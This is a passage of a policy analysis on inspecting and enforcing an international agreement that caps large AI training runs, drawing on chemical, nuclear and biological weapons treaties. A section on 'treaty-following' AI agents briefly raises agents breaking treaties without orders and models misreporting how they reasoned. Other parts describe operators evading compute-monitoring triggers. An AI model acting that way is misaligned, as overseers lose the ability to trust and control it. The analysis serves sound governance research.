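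Existing bodies would also need new legal powers. The OPCW has 193 member states and in March 2026 published a report on how AI affects the ban on chemical weapons. Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW still cannot compel an AI company to submit its safety tests for review. A treaty could grant that power, but it would not give the OPCW's chemists the expertise to audit a training run.

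The OPCW is the best precedent for a new treaty body because the Chemical Weapons Convention created it. Governments declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and the OPCW's secretariat chooses which to visit. For most commercial plants, it gives five days' notice and stays no more than a day. A limit on visits per country keeps the burden predictable. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and is not making a chemical weapon. To protect companies' trade secrets, inspectors can run their analytical software in a mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention.

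If inspectors arrived five days after giving notice, a site with 100,000 H100s could do 17% of a threshold run before the visit. The operator could also delete a job's files in minutes, whereas chemical traces can linger in pipes and drains. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on records already held off-site.

A suspicious host state can accept international inspectors more easily than a rival's officials. A new international inspectorate can also hire for the task, but it takes longer to set up. The first OPCW inspections began more than four years after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature.

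The Uppsala count suggests that a bilateral AI agreement would use the parties' own inspectors, but most of the bilateral treaties it covers were between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. China may find an international inspectorate more familiar, even in an agreement with one other country, because it has long received OPCW inspectors at its chemical plants but has never accepted American inspectors under a bilateral arms control treaty.

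### A regional body beside a global one

Argentina and Brazil combined the two approaches. In 1991, when both had advanced nuclear programmes and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, but during inspections they act for ABACC and follow its rules. Most of them otherwise work for their own country's nuclear institutions, so ABACC can draw on expertise it could not afford to employ permanently. Each government appoints two of the four commissioners who oversee the agency.

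Two neighbours with a joint inspectorate could agree to overlook each other's violations. Argentina and Brazil address this risk by having the IAEA inspect the same plants as ABACC, their joint inspectorate, under an agreement the four parties signed in December 1991. The two inspectorates coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each must reach its own conclusion.

The arrangement has worked even where a state wanted to protect industrial secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of its uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Resende, saying it wanted to protect their design. After months of negotiation, the IAEA accepted a restricted view. Inspectors could still account for the uranium that entered and left, much as the American inspectors at Votkinsk could account for missiles without seeing the assembly line.

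Daley's joint technical secretariat would resemble ABACC without the IAEA. That may be enough between the United States and China, since neither has much reason to hide the other's violations. Among fifty parties, a second inspectorate would be more valuable, because allies might well be lenient with one another. The ABACC model may also be impractical for a new agreement, because two teams must inspect every plant, and Argentina and Brazil built the agency after their relations had improved. A regional body could not monitor the example agreement by itself, because the two main parties are in different regions.

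### National regulators and private auditors

Both the IAEA and the OPCW rely on national authorities to collect declarations and receive inspectors. A state could give its regulator all the monitoring and inspection work, which is the best of the six options for speed and secrecy. A Chinese regulator, for example, could enter the Shanghai laboratory the same afternoon, under Chinese law, and read files that no foreigner would see.

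A national regulator's value as an inspector depends on who is breaking the agreement. It has a strong incentive to find a training run that a company is hiding from the government, but if the government ordered the run, the regulator works for the violator. Some proposals address this by having an international body certify a country's whole system of regulation. Expertise is also a problem. Chesterman (2021) observes in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that public agencies struggle to keep up with the private sector in technology regulation.

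Private auditors may have that expertise, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how a treaty can use them. Under its Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned tradable credits for cutting emissions. Private firms checked the claimed cuts and were accredited by a board that answered to the protocol's members. The project developers chose and paid their own auditors, which gave the auditors a reason to be lenient. The board suspended the accreditation of DNV, one of the largest firms, in 2008, and of SGS in 2009, after finding faults in how they worked. The suspensions show that an international board can discipline private auditors, but also that the system had been relying on two leading firms whose work fell short.

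In the example agreement, the secretariat could avoid part of this problem by choosing the auditor for each site and paying it from a common fund. It would still need auditors whom both governments trust with their secrets, and a firm with clients in one country may struggle to gain the other government's trust. A large cloud or chip company would also object to an auditor that works for its competitors.

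AI companies' own staff are the least independent choice. Sofi describes an Anthropic job advertisement for someone to design tests of whether its models could help make chemical weapons. He compares the role to a verification officer's, but notes that the employee answers to a board and a chief executive, who can overrule the findings or end the job. Such staff could supply records to an inspector, but a treaty could not sensibly count them as inspectors.

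### Proposals for AI inspectors

Chesterman proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the IAEA. States with advanced AI would share its benefits, and in return other states would accept limits on its dangerous uses. The main prohibition would cover autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and, more broadly, systems that people might be unable to control or contain. The agency would also set standards, gather information on rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies. As at the IAEA, a board of some member states would oversee the agency between annual meetings of all members.

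Sharing benefits would give smaller states a reason to join, which inspections alone would not. The agency could also bring in experts from industry and universities. But Chesterman acknowledges that the United States and China are especially wary of constraint by outside bodies. He also recounts that states resisted an IAEA database of nuclear materials partly because it might expose commercial information, and the agency encouraged them to keep national registers instead. The chip register in the example agreement could meet the same resistance. The proposed prohibition also would not automatically cover a large training run, so the parties would have to add oversight of such runs to the agency's mandate.

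Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with the OPCW's institutional form and the CTBTO's reliance on remote sensors. In their data, institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of party inspectors. The organisation would continuously monitor electricity grids, semiconductor exports, the use of cloud services and data that operators volunteer. It would make visits on a routine schedule, at members' request and in response to anomalies. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation that a challenge inspection requires.

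Continuous monitoring suits AI because a violation can take as little as a month. It is also less intrusive than permanent inspectors, although every member could still learn from a feed of electricity data when a rival's laboratory was busy. Its weakness is that governments and companies control most of the data, so a state planning to cheat could stop volunteering it. Procedures would also be harder to keep current than those for chemical weapons, the post's comparison. Inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work for chemicals, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the new organisation would have to keep rewriting its procedures. Rules based on FLOP counts are easier to maintain than rules under which inspectors must judge whether a model is dangerous, which favours the example agreement's narrow scope.

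National AI security institutes could begin sooner than either of these agencies. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test leading models under voluntary arrangements with developers. They know the technology and have handled company secrets. But they have worked mainly with finished models, and a treaty on training runs would need people who can check a data centre's logs and hardware.

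An institute's role would depend on its nationality. An American institute examining the Shanghai laboratory would be a party inspector, and China would see it as an arm of the American government, whereas a Chinese institute would be a national regulator. The institutes are therefore more useful as a source of trained people, whom they could lend to a joint secretariat as Argentine and Brazilian institutions lend inspectors to ABACC.

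*Treaty-Following AI* aims to reduce the need for inspectors. It proposes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, that would obey their government's instructions unless an action would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for possible conflicts with the treaty, consider plausible readings of the relevant clause, and possibly consult rulings by an arbitral body. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse to act if the risk was too high. For example, an agent managing a government computing cluster would refuse to start an undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP.

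If this worked, compliance would be immediate and inspectors would have fewer secrets to see, which the article argues would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. It also argues that ordinary agents pose a separate problem. An agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty without orders, and other states would find it hard to tell whether it had been ordered to. A government that intended to comply would then struggle to prove it.

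The technical evidence is mixed. In one experiment the article describes, AI-written legal submissions to a 2025 international moot court competition earned average to superior scores, although judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In another, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models to identify customary international law. The models described the correct method, but further questioning about how they had reached their answers showed that they had not used it. Later models may well do better.

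Even if the agents reasoned better about law, the hardest problem would remain. Each government would have to confirm that the other had deployed the treaty-following agent with the agreed instructions and had not later replaced it. *Treaty-Following AI* recognises this as a verification challenge. An engineer could also bypass the agent and start the training run by hand. The article deals with agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later, but companies carry out most frontier training runs. For the example agreement, treaty-following agents would be a useful addition to an operator's controls, but someone would still have to inspect the operator.

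### The inspection row for two parties and for fifty

The table below fills in the fourth task of the duty table twice, first for the United States and China alone and then for an agreement with fifty members. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

| Parties | Holder | Trigger | Deadline | Resources | Substitute holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | The inspection agency of the party that does not host the site | More than 1 million unexplained chip-hours in a week, if the operator cannot account for them within 48 hours; also 12 visits a year without a stated reason | On site within 48 hours of the trigger | 100 inspectors whom the host has approved in advance, two-year visas, jointly tested equipment and host escorts | The joint technical secretariat |
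| Fifty | The inspectorate of a new treaty body | The same mismatch; also one routine visit a year to each site with at least 10,000 covered chips | On site within 5 days of the trigger | A budget from all members, inspectors of many nationalities, regional offices and escorts from each national authority | A team from three national AI security institutes, which the treaty body picks by lot each January, excluding the host's |

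The trigger cannot be much lower without causing false alarms, because a measurement error of 5% at a site with 100,000 chips already amounts to 840,000 chip-hours a week. Larger sites would need more accurate sensors.

With two parties, the row assigns inspections to the parties' own inspectors because they can start soon and each government will believe its own people. The secretariat is the substitute in case a party chooses not to inspect, as Washington might to avoid upsetting a trade negotiation. If no American team reaches the Shanghai laboratory within 48 hours, the secretariat must send its own. If China refuses American officials altogether, the parties could reverse the two entries and have mixed teams from the secretariat inspect first, as ABACC does. Inspections would be somewhat slower, but someone would still be responsible for them.

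Inspection by the parties themselves becomes unmanageable with fifty members. If each could inspect every other, the agreement would create 2,450 pairings of inspector and host. Even if only ten members had large data centres, there would be 490 pairings. A single inspectorate would send one team to each site, and because it would visit every year as a matter of routine, its arrival would not amount to an accusation. However, it would respond more slowly. A site with 100,000 H100s could do 17% of a threshold run in five days, compared with 7% in 48 hours, so the regional offices would have to keep teams ready to travel.

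The fifty-party version also needs clauses that protect national technical means. In the Uppsala data, only bilateral treaties contain promises not to interfere with other states' satellites and sensors (ten cases) or bans on concealment from them (seven cases). Multilateral treaties can include such clauses too, as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe does. Without them, a member could legally hide a data centre's cooling equipment under a false roof, and the inspectorate might never learn that the site existed.

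## Deciding who can order an inspection and who can stop it

The inspection rows above list the team that travels to a site, but a treaty must also settle who can send the team and who can call it off. Governments seldom dispute this for scheduled visits, but it matters a great deal when one government suspects another of cheating and the accused wants to keep inspectors out.

Treaties provide for three kinds of inspection. A routine inspection checks a declared site within limits the parties set in advance. A special inspection is an extra visit that an inspectorate requests because the host's information is inadequate. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one state requests because it suspects another of a violation.

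### Routine inspections

Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement for states that have renounced nuclear weapons, the agency schedules routine inspections without asking its member states to vote. In return, it accepts limits on those inspections. A facility with no more than five kilograms of plutonium, or the equivalent in uranium, receives at most one routine visit a year. The annual limit for a larger reactor is a sixth of a person-year, or about two months of one inspector's time.

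Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week at most others. They can also make some visits without notice, chosen at random. Once inside, they may examine the plant's records but go only to points agreed beforehand. The host can reject individual inspectors, but if it does so repeatedly, the director general can take the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states.

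The example agreement would similarly allow up to 12 visits a year without a stated reason or a vote.

### Special inspections

The IAEA may request a special inspection if it considers the information a state has provided, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency to do its job. The agency and the state must then consult immediately. The agency can gain access to additional places only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, either can take the dispute to the agency's Board or to arbitration. The Board can also declare access essential and urgent, and call on the state to provide it without waiting for the arbitrators. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that nuclear material has not gone into weapons, and report this to the UN Security Council.

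The host country requested the first special inspection. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992), Romania's new government discovered that researchers under the former regime had conducted undeclared experiments with spent nuclear fuel, and it requested the inspection on 29 April 1992. The IAEA confirmed that the researchers had separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985. Its Board thanked Romania and informed the Security Council, but saw no need for further action.

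North Korea was a harder case. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) recounts that the country claimed to have extracted plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990. In July 1992, inspectors began to find that their samples of plutonium and waste did not match this account. They wanted to examine two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear research centre that seemed to hold undeclared waste. In September, North Korea let them see the visible part of a building at one site, which was under military control. They later received information that the building had an underground level.

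The agency first tried to arrange another informal visit, which an IAEA account describes as "less dramatic than a special inspection". North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, formally requested access. The Board declared access essential and urgent on 25 February. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still refused to admit the inspectors. On 1 April the Board found the country non-compliant and referred the case to the Security Council.

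Blix did not need a government to make the accusation, and the Board responded to the refusal within 51 days of his request. But he made that request about seven months after the first inconsistencies. In that time, a developer with 100,000 H100s could complete seven training runs at the threshold.

In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote that by November 2010 the agency had tried to carry out special inspections only twice, in Romania and North Korea. He partly blamed this small number on the Board's decision that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only", which some people took to mean that the agency need never use them. He thought the agency didn't need one in South Korea or Libya, because both countries cooperated. But Syria's government was withholding access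 to sites and people that could explain a suspected reactor, reportedly bombed by Israel in 2007. The agency had the authority to request a special inspection there, but no rule set a deadline for doing so.

### Challenge inspections

In 1984, the United States proposed challenge inspections for chemical weapons that would have let inspectors go anywhere at any time, with no right for the inspected country to refuse. According to an article published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the proposal shocked other governments because arms control monitoring then relied on satellites and other remote intelligence.

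The final rules are in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Any member may request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The requesting member sends the request to the OPCW's director-general and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is complete and forwards it to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

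The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. Three-quarters of all members, or 31, must vote against the inspection on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the vote.

The accused state must then admit the inspectors to the site, although an annex to the convention gives it up to 108 hours after they enter the country to do so. It may protect secrets unrelated to the convention and propose other ways to demonstrate compliance, but it must try to agree on these with the inspectors. The accuser can send an observer if the accused state consents. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it did, it may have to pay some of the costs.

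The test ban treaty, which is not yet in force, makes an inspection harder to start. According to the text published by the CTBTO (2023), a request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, on a state's national technical means, or on both. The accused state gets up to 72 hours to explain. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval needs at least 30 votes. The accuser and the accused may join the discussion but may not vote. If the Council approves, the inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request.

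The two treaties have opposite defaults when the Council does not act. The inspection goes ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention but not under the test ban treaty. Once a test ban inspection is under way, however, the default changes. The team sends a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members vote within 72 hours to end it. The team needs majority approval only to take further steps such as drilling or to stay beyond 60 days.

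The test ban treaty also has stiffer penalties for frivolous or abusive requests. The Council can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the Council.

### One request under three voting rules

Suppose American satellites find a large undeclared data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the United States asks to inspect it. China says the site only produces weather forecasts. Twelve council members vote against the inspection because they doubt the American evidence, and 20 abstain to avoid offending either country. Whether the inspection goes ahead depends on the agreement's voting rule.

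| Rule | Council | Votes that decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 members | 31 against would stop the inspection | It goes ahead, because only 12 voted against |
| Test ban treaty | 51 members | 30 in favour would approve the inspection | It does not take place, because at most 19 voted in favour |
| Consensus | The United States and China | Both must agree | It does not take place if China objects |

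The 20 abstentions help the United States under the chemical weapons rule and China under the test ban rule. If those members had voted in favour, the inspection would have gone ahead under either rule. Many governments would probably abstain in a dispute between the United States and China, so a rule that requires votes in favour of an inspection would help whichever country was accused. It would also better protect both countries against requests made mainly to spy on a laboratory.

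Neither treaty's rule works as written for a council of two, because both exclude the accuser and the accused from the vote and nobody would be left to take part. With no votes cast, an inspection would always go ahead under the chemical weapons rule and never under the test ban rule. A better rule for the example agreement would let an inspection go ahead unless both governments vote to cancel it. China could not block a sound request from the United States, which could still withdraw a mistaken one. A limit of, say, four challenge inspections a year for each side would discourage abuse.

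### Why no state has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. There appears to have been no request in the 17 months since that update. The OPCW's director-general told the Executive Council in October 2025 that the secretariat cannot initiate any investigation under the convention (OPCW, 2025).

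States have often accused each other of violating the convention. In its early years, the United States accused Iran and Cuba accused the United States. In November 2026, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* set out the British government's view that Russia is the gravest threat to the convention. It cited the 2018 nerve agent attack in England and the use of toxic chemicals against Ukrainian forces.

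One explanation is that governments have easier alternatives. The OPCW has sent other missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In a technical assistance visit, for example, a state asks the OPCW for help on its own territory, so inspectors don't have to enter the state it blames. Britain took a similar approach in its November statement, which praised a Ukrainian investigation and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible.

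These alternatives work well for identifying the chemical used in an attack, but they are much less useful for finding a stockpile that a country is hiding, which is where a challenge inspection would help most.

Fear of retaliation is harder to test. A government may worry that a country it accuses will respond by demanding to inspect its military sites. Britain held trial challenge inspections at its government facilities, and a workshop summary from the US Office of Justice Programs describes efforts to protect security and intelligence information during such inspections. This suggests that governments have this worry, but it doesn't show that the worry has stopped any of them from requesting an inspection.

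Syria is evidence against the idea that governments avoid requesting challenge inspections because they fear being inspected in return. On 7 April 2018, a gas attack on the rebel-held town of Douma killed about 43 people, according to Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A week later the United States, Britain and France launched missiles at Syrian targets, but none of them had requested a challenge inspection. Governments willing to bomb Syria are unlikely to have held back because Syria might ask to inspect them.

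Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful ally, but their post cites no individual cases. Russia, Syria's main ally, could not have blocked an inspection alone, since it has no veto in the OPCW's Executive Council. But it could veto sanctions in the Security Council, so a government might have decided that proving a violation would achieve little. A powerful ally is therefore a more plausible reason to expect weak consequences than to expect a blocked inspection.

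*U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that John Bolton, then an American under secretary of state, gave a more practical reason in 2002. He said that the OPCW had serious management problems and that burdening it with a challenge inspection would be risky. Some practical gaps remained at the end of May 2025, when 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies the team could use. But the OPCW has run difficult missions in Syria for a decade, so doubts about its competence explain less today than they did in 2002.

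The most favourable explanation for the absence of requests is that states comply because they know inspectors could arrive within days. This threat may have deterred other states, but it did not deter Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. By January 2026, information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 other sites may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that Bashar al-Assad's government had hidden, as reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

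The best-supported explanation for nearly three decades without a single inspection request is that states had easier alternatives, which they are on record as using. None of the other explanations accounts for such a long absence. All of these explanations would matter less if requesting an inspection did not require one government to accuse another.

### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for inspections, which go further than the test ban treaty. Under that treaty, sensor data can support a request for an inspection, but a state still has to make the request.

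Under an automatic trigger, the secretariat would have to order an inspection whenever a site's unexplained computing passed a fixed limit, which would take the decision away from governments. A trigger of this kind could also have shortened the seven months that the IAEA took to move from its first doubts about North Korea to a formal request.

The obvious objection is that these triggers would raise false alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of triggers to future work and give no error rates, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the example agreement covers 200 sites and the secretariat compares each site's records with its declarations every week, or 10,400 checks a year. If measurement errors push 1% of checks over the limit when sites are complying, there will be about 104 false alarms a year, or two a week. Now suppose one site does undeclared training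 for four weeks, and each weekly check has a 90% chance of catching it. That would add three or four true alarms, so about 29 of every 30 alarms would be false.

Sending a team after every alarm would exhaust the inspectors and give each government's engineers a hundred extra looks inside the other's data centres. The example agreement therefore first gives an operator 48 hours to explain the mismatch. If honest operators can use their records to clear up 95% of false alarms, only about five unnecessary inspections a year remain. If the cheating operator explains away half of its own alarms, the chance that at least one leads to an inspection within the four weeks is still about 91%, assuming each week's result is independent.

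In practice the results may not be independent. A badly calibrated sensor would raise the same false alarm every week, and a lie that convinced the secretariat once might convince it again. The secretariat would need to check its sensors regularly and treat repeated explanations from one site with more suspicion.

An operator that knows the limit can cheat by staying just below it. With a limit of 1 million unexplained chip-hours a week per site, four sites that each use 950,000 could complete a threshold run in just over 18 weeks, so the secretariat's running totals across sites need their own trigger. Random visits would also help, because an operator could not avoid them by staying below the limit. Missing data should count as an anomaly too, or an operator could avoid an alarm by unplugging the sensor.

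The largest gap is undeclared sites. The data centre in Inner Mongolia has no sensors to set off an alarm, although electricity records might reveal it if China shared them. The example agreement therefore needs challenge inspections as well as automatic ones. Its rules for ordering and stopping inspections could look like this:

| Inspection | What starts it | Who orders it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
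| Routine | The inspecting party's choice, up to 12 times a year | The inspecting party | Only the inspecting party |
| Automatic | More than 1 million unexplained chip-hours in a week, or missing sensor data, if the operator cannot account for it within 48 hours | The joint technical secretariat, which must issue the order | Both governments together, within 12 hours |
| Challenge | Evidence of an undeclared site or training run, up to four times a year | The government that holds the evidence | Both governments together, within 12 hours |

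The secretariat would have a duty to order automatic inspections, but a government could still choose not to request a challenge inspection. The agreement could narrow this gap by requiring each government to give the secretariat any satellite images of suspected undeclared data centres within 30 days, and by requiring the secretariat to order an inspection if the host could not explain them. Intelligence agencies would probably resist, because the images might reveal how good their satellites are.

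## Deciding who declares a violation

If American inspectors get into a data centre in Inner Mongolia, they will return with chip counts, photographs and copies of log files. Turning that evidence into a ruling involves three separate duties. Reporting sets out the facts, for example that the site holds 40,000 unregistered chips. Attribution establishes who is responsible, such as a ministry that ordered the work or a company that hid it from Beijing. Declaration is the formal decision that China has broken the agreement.

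Drafters can easily merge these duties, although the engineers who count the chips may not know who paid for them. Four systems have divided the work differently:

| System | Who reports the facts | Who attributes responsibility | Who declares a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors, through the director general | Seldom a separate step, because a state answers for all nuclear material under its control | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
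| Chemical attacks in Syria | The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission | A joint UN-OPCW team from 2015 to 2017; an OPCW team under a 2018 decision | The OPCW's Executive Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The accusing state | No standing body | No body has the duty |
| INF Treaty, until 2019 | Each party | Each party | Each party |

### The IAEA's findings on Iran

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance (the agency's term for a serious breach of a safeguards agreement) to the director general, who must send the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to put right any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". It must also report the finding to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

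Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, points out that the Statute gives the Board no time limit for that last step. In 1993 the Board found North Korea non-compliant and referred it to the Security Council on the same day. With Iran it waited both times:

| Step | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Director general reports to the Board | 10 November 2003 | 31 May 2025 |
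| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Board refers Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| Days from finding to referral | 133 | 454 |

In the first case, the longest delay came before the finding, which rested on facts the Board had known for 22 months. Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains that Iran had offered concessions in 2003. On the day the director general issued his report, Iran told the agency that it would suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections. By the summer of 2004, it had announced it would resume some of the work.

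The further wait between the September 2005 finding and Iran's referral to the Security Council may have helped win Russian and Chinese support. The Arms Control Association reported that both countries abstained on the finding, which passed by 22 votes to 1. Both voted for the referral in February 2006, according to the tally in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006). Their support mattered because either could have vetoed any Security Council action that followed.

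The second wait did not persuade Russia and China. They voted against the finding in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline, and against the referral in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). When the Security Council met on 27 October, both countries opposed putting the subject on the agenda. They lost by 11 votes to 2, as Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports, and could not block the item because no member can veto a procedural vote.

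When the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the referral, they complained in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Board had repeatedly "deferred its statutory reporting obligation" and that its patience had not improved cooperation. But the same four governments had sponsored the 2025 resolution that allowed the delay. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board promised only to "address the timing and content of the report" later, the same words it had used in 2005.

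An earlier referral might not have secured cooperation either. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the 2025 finding, and Iran has since argued that the damage makes safe access impossible. But the delay shows that a duty without a deadline can go unmet for over a year, even after a majority of the Board has found a breach.

### What the IAEA has to prove

Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished nuclear weapon, so the IAEA's model safeguards agreement lets the agency's Board act when the agency cannot rule out that nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Carlson (2022) argues in *IAEA safeguards* that the drafters wanted the Board to be able to report a state without proof of diversion. A state that blocks inspectors is in breach, whatever it may be hiding, because it prevents the agency from doing its job.

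Carlson does not think every gap in the evidence justifies a finding. International fact-finders usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, and the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. But a state that has failed to declare material must show that the failure had nothing to do with weapons. In 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities was non-compliance, and separately found that the agency could not rule out diversion.

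The Board has been more lenient with other states. In 2004 the director general reported that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it. The government said it had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them, which raised the question of whether the state was responsible. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. It treated Egypt's undeclared experiments the same way in 2005.

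Goldschmidt considers both cases clear non-compliance. He thinks politics influenced the Board, partly because South Korea was then taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. Carlson is more forgiving, and notes that poor training and weak regulators contributed to the failures in both countries. Both explanations could be true, but a state in Iran's position could reasonably complain that the standard was unclear.

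Goldschmidt would remedy this by treating any special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance unless it expressly says otherwise. The risk is that officials would avoid writing such reports and mention serious breaches only in the agency's annual review. He thinks they would not dare, because the breach might later turn out to be part of a secret weapons programme. He also points out that a finding of non-compliance need not lead to punishment. In 2004 the Board referred Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes.

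### Attributing chemical attacks in Syria

During the Syrian civil war, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to name the attacker. From 2015, a joint UN-OPCW team had the job of identifying attackers. Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms* reports that the team blamed Syrian government troops for several attacks with sarin and chlorine, and Islamic State militants for using sulphur mustard.

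The joint team's mandate would expire unless the Security Council renewed it, so Russia did not need to win support for closing the team. In 2017 Russia vetoed several resolutions to extend the mandate, and the team disbanded.

At the time of the gas attack on Douma in April 2018, no international body had the duty to establish who was responsible. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, called the lack of attribution a "major gap", according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*.

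The states that wanted attribution turned to the conference of all OPCW members, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018, after defeating five amendments, the members adopted a British-led proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. The decision required the OPCW's secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The new Investigation and Identification Team could investigate only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons use was at least likely and the joint team had reached no conclusion. The OPCW says the team works under the director-general's authority, so a Security Council veto cannot close it.

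In 2020 the team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in late March 2017. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) calls this the first time the secretariat had formally accused a member of breaking the ban on using chemical weapons.

In July 2020, more than three years after the attacks, the OPCW's Executive Council condemned them and drew a legal conclusion from the team's finding about who carried them out. According to HSToday, the Council reasoned that Syria could not have used these weapons if it had declared and destroyed its whole stockpile, so it must have broken that obligation too.

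### Russia's complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no organisation to check compliance. Article V has members consult each other about suspicions, and Article VI lets a member take a complaint to the Security Council, which may start an investigation. The accusing state therefore has to gather its own evidence, and no independent body has to test it.

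Russia used both articles in 2022 to accuse Ukraine and the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. A consultative meeting in September ended without consensus. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) notes that a large majority of the participating states rejected the allegations in their own statements. In October Russia filed a 310-page complaint and proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate it, as Lederer (2022) reported for the Associated Press.

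Only Russia and China voted for the resolution on 2 November, leaving it seven votes short of the nine it needed. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and ten members abstained. It would have set up the first Council-ordered investigation under the convention, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). Even if seven of the abstaining members had supported it, it could still have been vetoed by any of the three opponents, including the United States, which was among the accused.

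Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. That is a good reason to doubt the allegation, but a vote against opening an investigation does not establish the facts. Ukraine and the United States had no neutral body that could inspect the laboratories and clear them, and Russia could go on repeating the charge. An innocent government may therefore want a competent fact-finder as much as its accuser does.

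### The INF commission

The INF Treaty sent disputes to a Special Verification Commission, where American and Soviet (later Russian) officials met if either side asked. The commission had no neutral members and no tie-breaking vote, so it could resolve a dispute only if both governments agreed.

In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it. The commission did not meet to discuss the dispute until November 2016, and a second meeting in December 2017 did not settle it. By then the United States had publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was below the treaty's limit of 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile defence launchers in Romania.

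The two governments had no shared evidence to settle the question, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach. Its NATO allies supported the finding, and Russia rejected it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister near Moscow, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not show the missile's range.

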